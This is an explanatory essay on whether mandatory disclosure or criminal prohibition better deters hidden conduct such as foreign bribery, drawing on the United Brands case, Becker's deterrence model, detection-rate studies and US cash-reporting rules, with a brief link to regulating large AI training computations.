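# Mandatory Disclosure or Criminal Prohibition: Two Ways to Deter Covert Conduct

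## What is the difference between requiring disclosure and banning an act?

Mandatory disclosure and criminal prohibition are two ways a government can discourage secret conduct. A prohibition makes the act itself an offence, while mandatory disclosure creates a legal duty to report an activity to an authority, the public or both, whether or not the activity is lawful. The US Congress debated the two at length in 1976 and 1977, when it was deciding how to deal with American companies that bribed foreign officials. The same choice now arises over the very large computations that produce AI models.

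The choice is hardest for covert conduct, where the people involved hide what they do and so hold most of the evidence. At hearings published as *Foreign Payments Disclosure* (1977), the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance read out Senator Frank Church's list of the ways companies had hidden payments abroad. The list included double bookkeeping, Swiss bank accounts, shell companies in Liechtenstein, secret intermediaries and code books.

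### One payment and three possible offences

In September 1974 United Brands, the American company behind Chiquita bananas, put $1.25 million into the Swiss bank accounts of Honduran officials. It had agreed to pay another $1.25 million the following spring, according to a complaint later filed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator (summarised in SEC, 1975). Honduras wanted to tax banana exports at 50 cents per 40-pound box, which would have cost the company $7.5 million in 1974 (Vasil, 2020). The company paid the officials to have the tax reduced.

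United Brands' chief executive, Eli Black, killed himself in February 1975. The SEC's staff made routine inquiries because of his death and came upon a bribe that nobody had been looking for, as Sommer (1975), one of the SEC's commissioners, recounted that June.

A law could punish three separate things here: making the payment, keeping silent about it, and falsifying records. In 1974 no American statute expressly banned bribing foreign officials, and Vasil stresses that the SEC sued United Brands for failing to tell its investors. The core of the complaint was that the company had filed its required reports but left the payment out. The SEC also alleged that false entries in the company's books had concealed about $750,000 in payments to officials of a European government over five years. According to the SEC, the company accepted a permanent injunction against such violations in January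 1976 without admitting or denying the allegations.

Prosecutors eventually charged United Brands over the payment too, but indirectly. In 1978 the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to pay the $2.5 million, and the court fined it $15,000, the maximum, according to the company history *United Brands Company*. The *Notice of Plea Agreement in United States V. Control Data Corporation* (1978) shows some of the laws available to prosecutors. In that case, also about foreign payments, the charges came under two laws that do not prohibit bribing foreign officials: the wire fraud statute and the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires reports of large movements of cash.

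A disclosure-first regime permits an activity but requires people to report it. Its main penalties are for failing to file a required report (a non-disclosure offence) and for filing a report known to be untrue or incomplete (a false-report offence). President Gerald Ford proposed such a regime in August 1976 as the alternative to a bill in Congress that would have banned bribing foreign officials. His Foreign Payments Disclosure Act would have required American businesses to report payments connected with foreign government business, whether proper or improper, above a reporting threshold. This threshold, the size at which the duty to report begins, would have been a sum of money set by the Secretary of Commerce. The maximum criminal penalties in the two bills compare as follows.

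| Conduct | Bill | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing a foreign official | Ban | $10,000 and two years in prison | $10,000 |
| Knowingly filing no report | Disclosure | $10,000 and one year | $100,000 |
| Filing a false or incomplete report | Disclosure | $100,000 and three years | $500,000 |

An individual who lied about a bribe under Ford's bill therefore risked a fine ten times the one the rival bill set for paying a bribe. A heavy penalty for lying suits a system that depends on reports, because an inspector may notice a missing report but has no reason to look further into a plausible false one. This penalty also covered people who should have known that their report was wrong, so a manager could not escape it by not asking.

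A combined regime bans an act and also requires people to report it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 comes close. It bans bribing foreign officials and requires companies to keep accurate books, but it does not require them to report each payment.

### Who receives the report

A report can go to an authority in confidence, to the public, or to an authority first and the public later. A confidential report reaches only officials with legal powers, such as prosecutors, tax inspectors and regulators, so only they can respond.

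Rogers told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs* that United Brands had pleaded with the SEC to keep its payment confidential and had asked the State Department to intercede. The department refused, and the SEC insisted on disclosure. The *Wall Street Journal* then learned of the payment, and the company issued a press release before the newspaper could print the story.

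Many different people acted on the news. Trading in the company's shares stopped for almost a week and a shareholder sued, although *United Brands Company* also records that major shareholders stayed with the firm. The president of Costa Rica threatened to cancel every contract with United Brands unless it named any Costa Rican officials it had bribed. In Honduras, the army overthrew the head of state, General Oswaldo López Arellano, in what Time called a bloodless coup.

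Publicity took effect quickly, without the safeguards of a trial. A Honduran government spokesman said that López had refused the offer, and when the company pleaded guilty three years later, the official it named was a former economy minister. López had lost office long before then. People can act on a report before anything is proved, which helps when proof is scarce but can harm anyone the report wrongly implicates.

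Under Ford's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would receive each report and send copies to the Justice Department, the State Department and the tax authority, and to the SEC if it regulated the company. The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's agreement, could pass the contents to foreign governments, nearly all of which had their own laws against bribery. Congressional committees could see a report on request. After a year it would become public, unless the Secretary of State or the Attorney General objected in writing on grounds of foreign policy or a pending case. The delay was meant to protect commercial secrets and ease diplomatic trouble. Reports had to name the recipients, so once they were public, voters abroad could learn which of their officials had taken money, and a rival company could find out why it had lost a contract. That rival would often have been American. The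 chairman of the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance told the subcommittee that in most of the payments known by then, American firms had been competing with each other for the same business.

Plume (2021), in *Finding a Better Disinfectant*, argues that public disclosure rules often fail because consumers cannot absorb the information, and that the rules sometimes cause what they were meant to curb. His example is executive pay at large American companies, which rose faster after the SEC introduced detailed disclosure rules in the early 1990s. He would rather have companies report in confidence to regulators who supervise them closely, as bank examiners do. The timing of the pay increases does not show that disclosure caused them, and pay is a poor guide to bribery because an executive who learns what rivals earn can ask for more without shame. Information overload is also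 less of a worry when one prosecutor or cheated competitor is enough to start a case. However, any reporting duty does need an official who can inspect the books, as Plume's preferred system would provide.

### The expected penalty

Economists describe deterrence with a simple model. It comes from Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. He later said, in Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, that the idea came to him when he was late for a student's examination and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the car park, and took the street. (He got no ticket.)

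The reprint of the original essay, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gives the rule in general form. People commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For someone who weighs only gains and losses, and who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the rule comes down to this. The person refrains when

**p × f > g**

Here *g* is the gain from the violation. The penalty, *f*, is the monetary value of everything the violator loses if caught, including any prison term as well as fines. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that the violation is both discovered and proved. The product *p × f* is the expected penalty. The formula follows from Becker's. The violator ends up with *g − f* with probability *p* and with *g* otherwise, for an average of *g − p × f*. When that average is below zero, the violation leaves the violator worse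 off on average.

To deter an act, the penalty has to exceed the gain, *g*, divided by the probability of detection, *p*. *What is a Business Crime?* (Booth, 2007) gives the example of insider trading, where the culprit should pay three times the gain if the authorities detect one case in three. American law allows a fine of three times the gain on top of repayment of the profit, so at that rate of detection the expected penalty is four-thirds of the gain.

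A penalty can be far too small to deter a bribe, as it was for United Brands. Suppose the $2.5 million bribe had saved the company the whole $7.5 million tax for one year, leaving it $5 million better off. If the chance of discovery and proof had been one in ten, only a penalty above $50 million would have made the bribe unprofitable on average. The actual fine of $15,000 would not have deterred the company even if conviction had been certain. Any real deterrent came from the other losses, such as the halt in trading, the lawsuits and the threatened contracts, and most of those depended on the payment becoming public.

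Raising the chance of conviction (*p*) has the same effect on someone who is indifferent to risk as raising the penalty (*f*) by the same proportion. People who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction, and people who dislike it respond more to a heavier penalty. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more. It is an open question whether corporate managers respond the same way. Very heavy penalties can also weaken deterrence if they make juries unwilling to convict.

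A disclosure-first regime adds an option to the same calculation, because a person can refrain, act and report, or act and hide. Someone who reports keeps the gain *g* but suffers a loss *r* from how investors, customers and foreign prosecutors respond. Someone who hides faces an expected penalty of *p × f* for silence or a false report. The regime therefore stops the act only if *r* and *p × f* are both larger than *g*. If *r* is small, people carry on the activity openly. If *p* is small, they carry it on in secret, much as they would under a ban, so a reporting duty still needs some chance of catching the people who ignore it.

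The model leaves out shame, habit and respect for law. Becker accepted that many people would not commit a profitable crime even if there were no danger of detection. The Norwegian jurist Johannes Andenaes had given this much more weight in *General Prevention* (1952), where he distinguished three effects of punishment on the public: it frightens people, strengthens their moral inhibitions, and builds habits of obedience. He thought inhibition and habit were more valuable to a lawmaker than fear because they restrain even people who don't expect to be caught. Fear can also turn into habit. In occupied cities during the Second World War, householders who felt no loyalty to the occupier blacked out their windows each night, at first because detection was certain and eventually out of habit.

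Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, observed that criminal law conveys disapproval as well as a threat. If people already think an act is wrong, conscience and the fear of public judgment continue to restrain them when enforcement is weak, at least for a time. If an act is wrong only because a statute forbids it, obedience depends essentially on enforcement. Legislators condemn bribery itself when they ban it, but only its concealment when they just require companies to report it. Even the officials who drafted Ford's bill granted that a ban would have been a more forceful condemnation and would have helped some companies resist demands for money. Public reports also expose payers to shame, because they have to answer for the payment to customers and neighbours. Nobody knew how large any of these effects were, and Andenaes complained in 1966 that almost no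 one was doing the research.

Booth holds that the state should criminalise conduct only when milder sanctions fail to deter it. On that principle, a reporting duty should be considered before a ban. But a reporting duty backed by criminal penalties is hardly mild, and enforcing it also depends on evidence that the people involved have strong reason to hide. The remaining question is which of the two deters more when the state can observe little of the conduct.

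## Why are bans hard to enforce when evidence is scarce?

To convict someone of breaking a ban, a prosecutor has to prove that the act took place, that the accused did it and usually that the accused had a guilty purpose. Householders call the police after a burglary, but people seldom report bribery. The company wants the contract, the official wants the money, and both risk punishment if either talks. The people it harms, such as taxpayers or a competitor with a better offer, usually don't know that anyone paid a bribe.

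Even when the authorities can show that a payment was made, they may not be able to show why. The company's books may record a bribe as a consultant's commission, and the consultant may have done some real work. The person who carried the money may live in a country that won't compel him to testify. Purpose is hard to establish even with plenty of documents. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) collected alleged frauds at large American companies but could not establish intent, because the parties had settled every case before a verdict. Executives have good reason to settle, since their liability insurance doesn't cover them if they are convicted.

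Companies are also hard to convict. The legal scholar Cronin explains in *Fixing Fraud* (2024) that, under the traditional English rule, prosecutors can convict a company only by proving the guilt of someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will". In a large company, senior people may have deliberately avoided learning about the offence.

To enforce a ban, the authorities must discover a violation and then prove it, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. If they discover one violation in four and can prove one in five of those, they can prove only 5% of all violations.

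Suppose a company stands to gain $10 million from a bribe and the penalty is $50 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the bribe leaves the company $7.5 million better off on average, even though the penalty is five times the gain. To deter the bribe, the government would have to raise the chance of detection above 20% ($10 million divided by $50 million) or the penalty above $200 million ($10 million divided by 5%). President Ford's officials made a similar argument in 1976 when they opposed a ban on foreign bribery.

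A legislature can quadruple a penalty with a vote, but quadrupling the probability of detection takes investigators, money and help from foreign governments. Becker's analysis favoured heavy fines and little detection, because a fine only moves money from the offender to the state, while investigators use up resources. Later economists have found several reasons why this approach works less well than it does in theory.

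### The limits of heavier penalties

Fines are limited by what offenders can pay. A company worth $80 million can lose no more than that, whatever fine the statute sets, and 5% of $80 million is $4 million, much less than the $10 million gain. Prison can deter managers whose company cannot pay, but prison terms are limited too. *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime* (Stanley, 1995) discusses a related problem that the economist George Stigler raised in 1970: someone who already faces the maximum penalty has nothing more to lose by doing further harm, such as threatening a witness.

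Courts may also want stronger proof before they impose a ruinous penalty, much as Becker expected juries to do. If quadrupling the penalty cut the chance of conviction to a quarter of what it was, the expected penalty would not change.

Prosecutors can also become cautious. In 2002 a court convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying documents from its audits of the energy company Enron. The firm collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. According to Cronin, the Justice Department wanted to spare employees and shareholders from another such collapse, so it began offering companies deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, a company cooperates and accepts conditions, and prosecutors drop the charges if it meets them. Cronin adds that later research found little evidence that convictions destroy companies,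 except perhaps those that depend on their reputation. Prosecutors still settle most serious corporate cases this way.

Violators can also respond to higher penalties by hiding better. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) criticizes theories of law enforcement for treating detection as something only the state works at, although violators shred papers, avoid taking notes and set up offshore companies. With a fine of $100,000, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the violator, and doubling the fine doubles that value. In the bribery example, a percentage point is worth $500,000 when the penalty is $50 million and $2 million when it is $200 million. The economist Arun Malik used the same reasoning in 1990 to show that the highest possible fine may not be the best one. Whatever violators spend on hiding is also a loss to society because it produces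 nothing useful.

Suppose now that the company can pay $5 million for a chain of offshore firms that lowers the detection probability from 5% to 1%.

| Penalty | Offshore firms | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Average profit from the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No | 5% | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $50 million | Yes | 1% | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $200 million | No | 5% | $10 million | $0 |
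| $200 million | Yes | 1% | $2 million | $3 million |

The offshore firms are worth their price only at the higher penalty. The company then buys them, and the bribe is still profitable. The company is worse off than before the increase, but its expected penalty has fallen from $2.5 million to $2 million. Stanley reports that both effects can occur together, and that a heavier penalty can lead to more crime when concealment has a large fixed cost. The company can reuse its offshore firms, so a second bribe with a gain of $2.2 million, which would not have been worth the risk at the old penalty, now is. These results come from a model, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

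An obvious answer is to punish concealment too. Stanley would raise the penalty with the effort that went into hiding, so that offenders never gained by hiding. His proposal assumes that once the authorities catch an offender, they can easily tell how much he concealed, as when a police officer sees a radar detector on a speeding driver's dashboard. Sanchirico is much less hopeful, because punishing a cover-up gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up, and punishing that gives them a reason to hide the next layer. To discourage all of it, courts would have to punish each layer more heavily than the one beneath it, but they could not reliably tell the layers apart.

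Sanchirico's account fits corporate bribery better, because not writing a memo leaves no visible evidence. His argument also applies to disclosure laws. A heavy penalty for false reports, like the one in Ford's bill, gives people more reason to hide that a report is false.

Sanchirico would keep the penalties for perjury and obstruction but put more effort into making concealment less effective. For example, investigators can question witnesses without letting them consult notes, which makes a detailed false story harder to keep consistent. They can also offer deals to insiders, which gives each conspirator a reason to secretly keep copies of documents the others want to destroy.

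### How often do the authorities find hidden wrongdoing?

Nobody can count the violations that stayed hidden, so researchers must infer their number from the ones that came to light. One way is to study companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny, as Arthur Andersen's clients did when the firm collapsed after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors while journalists and investors looked for the next fraud among them.

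Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients. The usual chance of exposure is then a simple ratio:

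**chance of exposure = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed**

If fraud had surfaced at 3% of the other companies and 9% of the former Andersen clients, the chance of exposure would be one in three. The actual ratio depended on how the researchers defined fraud. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections to company accounts, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases. They trusted the first two most, because new auditors were well placed to find that kind of misconduct. Combining those two gave a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They concluded that about one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud in an average year.

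The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups is fairly well supported. Andersen's clients had shown no more signs of fraud than other companies between 1998 and 2000, and the two groups looked alike again between 2004 and 2006. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is doubtful. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the usual chance of exposure is below a third. Fraud is also easier to expose than to prove, so the detection probability that matters for a criminal ban must be lower still.

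The best-known estimate for foreign bribery is far lower. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017) looked for companies that resembled known bribers. They began with 6,857 companies that had foreign sales at some time between 1975 and 2010, including 108 that the American authorities had pursued for bribery. They built a statistical model of the traits that set those 108 apart, such as size, debt, research spending and business in corrupt countries, and flagged every company that scored above a threshold for at least five years in a row. The authorities had caught 100 of the 1,567 flagged companies, or 6.4%.

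This method assumes that the flagged companies did pay bribes and that bribers who escape resemble those who are caught. The researchers acknowledge that the traits might instead be those of companies the authorities prefer to pursue. Other settings of the model gave figures such as 1.9% and 7.5%, so the exact number is uncertain.

The conclusion that bribery pays would hold even with a much larger error. On average, the detection probability would have to rise to 52.8% before bribery stopped being profitable. If it stayed at 6.4%, the total cost to a company caught bribing would have to rise 8.3-fold. Officials control only part of that cost, mainly fines and the fees of outside monitors. If only that part changed, it would have to rise about 22-fold, to 38.5% of the company's market value. Few governments would impose such fines routinely. The calculation leaves out the personal consequences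 for managers, including prison.

Price-fixing cartels have received more study. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) estimated that the authorities discover fewer than one cartel in five, with a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. Ecologists trap, mark and release some animals, then later trap a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. Ormosi treated companies that the European Commission had caught more than once as recaptured animals. Ormosi later extended the data to 588 companies that the Commission caught between 1985 and 2009.

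Other economists estimate the chance of detection from how long cartels last. If detected cartels lasted four years on average, about a quarter of them must have ended each year. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) uses this method to put the chance of detection in Peru at 18% to 31% a year. The earlier American and European studies it surveys range from 10% to 23%. Both the animal-counting method and the duration method use only cartels that the authorities eventually found, so their results are upper limits for cartels in general.

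The figures for cartels and bribery cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. A cartel that runs a 15% risk of detection every year has about a 56% chance of being detected within five years, whereas the 6.4% for bribery covers a company's conduct over more than three decades. On these figures, bribery is much less likely to be detected. A likely reason is that a cartel has several members who might confess and customers who may notice the prices, while a bribe may have only two parties.

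### Can a rarely enforced ban still deter?

A low detection rate does not show that a ban has failed, because prosecutions don't include the offences that people decided not to commit. Davies and Ormosi used simulations to estimate how much cartel harm is deterred. On cautious assumptions, the authorities detect at most a sixth of the harm that cartels could do, but deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes. This is good evidence that a ban can work when detection rates are low. But cartels are policed by established enforcement agencies, so the evidence doesn't show that a ban would work as well if the authorities hardly ever caught anyone.

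A ban might deter through stigma even with few convictions, but the evidence from companies is discouraging. Karpoff and colleagues measured damage to reputation as the fall in a company's value that fines, legal costs and corrected accounts could not explain. Companies that faced only bribery charges suffered no measurable damage to their reputations. Their shares fell by 2.6% on average when the news came out, and their bribes still earned them a small profit after all the costs. The 13 companies that also faced charges of financial fraud lost 33% on average, more than half of it from damage to reputation.

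Investors and business partners apparently punish a company much more for deceiving them than for bribing somebody else. This evidence comes from only thirteen companies, but if the pattern is real, lying to investors about a bribe could cost a company more than the bribe itself. Share prices also don't show when a manager refuses to pay a bribe because he doesn't want to be a criminal.

A ban also gives companies a reason to police their own staff. Karpoff and colleagues cite an estimate that Walmart spent $520,000 per working day complying with the American law against foreign bribery. Such spending shows that the company took the law seriously, but not that its staff paid fewer bribes.

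British law goes further, with offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and, for large companies, fraud. If an employee or associate commits the underlying crime, the company is guilty too unless it can prove that it had suitable safeguards. Cronin praises this design because it puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. Prosecutors no longer have to show that a senior manager was involved, but they still have to prove that somebody committed the underlying crime. The offence therefore does more to make companies liable than to uncover the crime. Cronin also thinks that large companies have little to fear while they can count on a settlement.

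Whistleblowers help most with discovery, since they have the evidence that the state lacks. Many countries protect them by law against retaliation. Nyreröd argues in *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes* that this protection has mostly been too weak to bring employees forward, because speaking up usually harms them anyway and employers have many ways to discourage it. Nyreröd and Cronin both want the state to pay for information, as some American agencies do.

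A severe ban can also frighten off the insiders whose evidence it depends on. From 1996, Peru let cartel members escape administrative fines if they gave information, but the penal code still exposed them to prosecution, and nobody came forward. Peru repealed the criminal penalty in 2008. The first application for leniency arrived in 2012, and there were 27 by 2022. Galano and García Oré think the repeal was probably one of several causes, and the four-year gap supports their caution. Peru made cartels a crime again in 2020, when applications had stopped growing. Three years later, it exempted companies from prosecution if they had earned full immunity by confessing.

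## How does a duty to disclose change what must be proved?

A reporting duty can spare prosecutors from having to prove why money changed hands, the hardest part of a bribery case. Suppose the law requires companies to report every payment above $100,000 connected with a foreign government contract, whether it is an honest commission or a bribe. A prosecutor who finds an unreported payment of $1 million then has to prove only that the company knowingly made it and did not report it truthfully. Calling the money a consultant's fee is no defense, because the company had to report consultants' fees too.

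| What the prosecutor must prove | Ban on bribery | Non-disclosure offence | False-report offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The accused paid or offered something of value | The accused made a payment above the reporting threshold | The facts of the payment differ from the report |
| Purpose | The accused meant to influence an official | Nothing | Nothing, unless the form asks for the purpose |
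| Report | Nothing | The accused filed none | The report is untrue or incomplete |
| Knowledge | The accused knew the money was for an official | The accused knew of the payment | The accused knew, or under some laws should have known, that the report was wrong |

To prove bribery under American law, prosecutors need evidence of an exchange, a favour in return for money, which the parties usually agree on in private. A separate offence therefore forbids officials to accept certain gifts, whether or not they gave anything in return. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) describes this offence as bribery without the element that is hardest to prove. A non-disclosure offence also requires no proof of an exchange, but it lets the payer go ahead lawfully by filing the report.

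False reports are harder to prove, and the difficulty depends on what the form asks. Bank records can contradict a false date, amount or recipient. But if the form also asks what the payment was for, the company can write "consulting", and the prosecutor must again prove the actual purpose. Intermediaries create a similar problem. A company may truthfully report a fee to a consultant who then gives half of it to a minister, and the prosecutor must show that the company knew or should have known about the transfer.

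### Finding what nobody reported

A reporting duty deters better than a ban only if unreported activity is easier to detect than wrongful activity is to prove. Suppose a company would gain $10 million from a payment, the penalty for not reporting it is $50 million, and reporting it would cost $12 million in lost business and reputation. If the authorities catch 30% of the companies that stay silent, a silent company faces an expected penalty of $15 million and ends up $5 million worse off on average. Reporting would leave it $2 million worse off, so the company does best by not making the payment.

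If the authorities catch only 5% of those who fail to disclose, the expected penalty falls to $2.5 million and the average gain from staying silent is $7.5 million. The average gain from a bribe of the same value would be the same under a ban with the same penalty and detection probability, so the duty deters no better than the ban.

| Cost of reporting | Chance of catching silence | Result of reporting | Average result of silence | Company's best choice |
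|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 30% | −$2 million | −$5 million | Refrain |
| $12 million | 5% | −$2 million | +$7.5 million | Pay and hide it |
| $8 million | 30% | +$2 million | −$5 million | Pay and report it |
| $8 million | 5% | +$2 million | +$7.5 million | Pay and hide it |

When reporting costs only $8 million, the company can report the payment and still gain $2 million, so no penalty for silence can stop it from paying. If the authorities catch more than 16% of silent companies, the company makes the payment and reports it. That may satisfy a government that mainly wants to know about the activity, but not one that wants to end it.

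Detection requires both discovering a violation and proving it. In the earlier example of a ban, the authorities discovered one violation in four but could prove only one in five of those. Suppose a reporting duty leaves discovery unchanged but lets prosecutors prove four in five of the cases they find. The detection probability rises from 5% to 20%, so a $50 million penalty has an expected value of $10 million, which just cancels the gain. Even if prosecutors could prove every case, the probability would be only 25%. If the authorities had discovered just one violation in six, the same penalty could not have deterred the payment even with proof in every case.

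A duty to disclose can also make discovery somewhat easier. An auditor enforcing a ban has to work out which of a thousand payments were bribes, while one enforcing a reporting duty can compare the payments with the reports and investigate whatever is missing. This works only if the activity leaves traces that the people involved do not control. A suitcase of cash may leave no record, but a transfer leaves records at two banks, and the large computations that produce AI models use a great deal of electricity.

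Some people will stay silent under almost any realistic system. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, modelled companies that must publish bad news when their true value falls below a set line. In the model, both the chance of detection and the fine grow with the amount a company has to hide. The companies with the worst news therefore publish it, while those just below the line break the law and say nothing. Among companies that know their own value and have to publish it, the share that obeys is

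**1 − 1 ÷ ((1 + ρ) × q)**

where *q* measures how intensively the authorities look and *ρ* how heavily they punish. When *ρ* is 1, the fine just equals the damage the company caused. If *q* is 0.6 and *ρ* is 1, only 17% obey. Raising *ρ* by half brings the share to 33%, and raising *q* by half brings it to 44%. Detection has the larger effect because a company that the authorities catch pays the fine and also loses the benefit of hiding.

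### What reports save

Reports can also make enforcement cheaper. The standard analysis, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), adds reports to Becker's model of deterrence. In the model, people weigh only average gains and losses, and some would gain more than others from a harmful act. The authority cannot see who has committed the act, but it can examine people at random. Each examination costs money and always reveals the truth. An offender who admits the act pays a fixed sum and escapes examination, while one who stays silent risks a much larger fine.

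An offender will report if the price of reporting, *r*, is no higher than the expected penalty for silence:

**r ≤ p × f**

Suppose the fine is $50 million and the authority examines one company in five. The expected penalty is $10 million, so the authority charges $10 million to any company that reports. Companies that would gain less than $10 million refrain and the others go ahead, just as they would have without reports.

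The saving comes from conducting fewer examinations. If 300 of 1,000 companies commit the act and each examination costs $100,000, an authority that examines 200 companies without reports would spend $20 million. With reports, the 300 offenders would come forward, and the authority would spend $14 million examining a fifth of the other 700. The fines would total $3 billion either way, because 60 offenders would pay $50 million each without reports and 300 would pay $10 million each with them.

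Offenders might try to pay less by admitting only to a lesser act. To prevent this, Kaplow and Shavell propose examining people less often the more they admit. Suppose a company pays $10 million if it admits the worst act and $5 million if it admits a minor one. The authority should then examine 20% of those who admit nothing, 11% of those who admit the minor act and none of those who admit the worst. A company that committed the worst act but admits only the minor one pays $5 million and has a one-in-nine chance of paying another $45 million. That comes to $10 million on average, so it gains nothing by lying.

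People who dislike risk benefit too, since they pay a known sum instead of risking an examination. The state can also threaten to imprison offenders who don't disclose, and rarely have to imprison anyone.

The result depends on examinations being the main expense. If processing a report and collecting the payment cost more than $25,000 in the example above, the scheme would lose money. Reports also save nothing where officers have to watch everybody. Even if some drivers told the police in advance about their illegal turns, the police would still need as many officers at the roadside to catch the drivers who didn't.

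Disclosure-first regimes differ from this model in two ways. Innocent people also have to report, so the authority handles many more reports. And in the model the government sets what a person loses by reporting, whereas in a disclosure-first regime much of that loss depends on how outsiders react. If their reactions would cost a company $12 million and the expected penalty for silence is $10 million, a company that makes the payment will hide it. The loss is greater still if the act is itself a crime, and a duty to report it may then conflict with the right against self-incrimination.

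Kaplow and Shavell thought governments often reduced penalties too little for people who came forward. They added that some offenders stay silent because they misjudge the risk or do not realise the rule covers them, and others because they know they are unlikely to be caught.

### Reports from banks

A government can avoid relying on the offender by requiring someone else to report. A bank that accepts cash knows how much came in and who brought it, and it usually has far less reason than its customer to keep quiet. American banks, casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and identify the person who made the transaction. Banks must file them whether or not they suspect anything, and they file separate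 reports on transactions that look suspicious.

An obvious way to avoid the report is to split the money, so that someone with $18,000 deposits $9,000 today and $9,000 next week. American law makes it an offence to split a sum for this purpose, even if the person earned the money honestly. Prosecutors must therefore prove purpose again, but this is easier because they need to show only that the customer wanted to avoid a report. A long series of deposits just under $10,000 is good evidence of that. Since 1987 banks have also had to add together transactions on the same day if they know that the same person is behind them.

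Police and other officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that criminals know about the reporting rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes other kinds of detection more likely. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), financial institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of apparent splitting of transactions to avoid a report in each year from 2019 to 2023. These reports record suspicions rather than convictions, and a shop that takes in about $9,000 a day could produce a similar pattern.

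The cash reports themselves lead to few new cases. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, traced about 35 cases a year to them between 2020 and 2022, when institutions were filing around 18 million reports a year. That is roughly one case for every half a million reports. Other agencies seldom record which cases began with a report. Investigators using FinCEN's portal had opened only 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed in the ten years to 2023. That figure leaves out agencies that download the reports to their own systems. When GAO included most of those systems for 2023, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during that year.

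The reports are more useful once an investigation has begun. About 91% of the law enforcement agencies in GAO's survey called them important, mostly because they contain account details. According to Vixio's *US Agencies Report Continued Satisfaction With FinCEN Data Tools*, the FBI linked almost 15% of its active investigations in 2023 and a third of its complex financial cases to cash or suspicious activity reports. But those figures combine both kinds of report, and 64% of the agencies told GAO that they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports alone.

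None of these figures measures deterrence. A launderer who gives up on banks and pays a courier to carry cash abroad never appears in the reports, although the rule has raised his costs. In a separate review, GAO (2024) found that the government lacked the data to tell whether its efforts against financial crime were working. The available evidence supports only the claim that cash reports help investigators trace suspects they have already identified and make laundering less convenient.

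Most of the reports concern lawful business, and their number has grown partly because the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that this would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. Institutions filed 20.5 million reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the department might raise the threshold and give banks credit for longtime customers.

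The Treasury has instead lowered the reporting threshold along parts of the Mexican border, where it suspects drug cartels of moving cash. An order in force from September 2026 to March 2027 requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest* (2026) notes that FinCEN is already encouraging businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under $1,000. A lower threshold makes reporting harder to evade, but it also means reporting many more ordinary customers.

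Some countries apply the same idea to tax advisers, who must disclose the avoidance schemes they sell and sometimes the clients who use them. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues that this deters clients, because they can expect closer audits, and makes the schemes less profitable, because governments close them sooner. Advisers have more reason than banks to resist, since the schemes are their product. In Mexico, schemes tailored to one client were exempt below a certain size, so advisers relabelled standard schemes as tailored ones.

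### Punishing blameless people for paperwork

Because a reporting duty also covers honest activity, the state may punish someone whose only fault was not filing a form. Legal scholars discuss such offences as proxy crimes, which Bystranowski and Mungan define as conduct that is harmless in itself but that the law punishes to reduce some other harm. The usual example is possessing burglary tools. Bystranowski and Mungan include non-disclosure offences because people with something to hide are more likely to commit them. For instance, a company that has dumped waste illegally is more likely than others to break the rules on environmental records.

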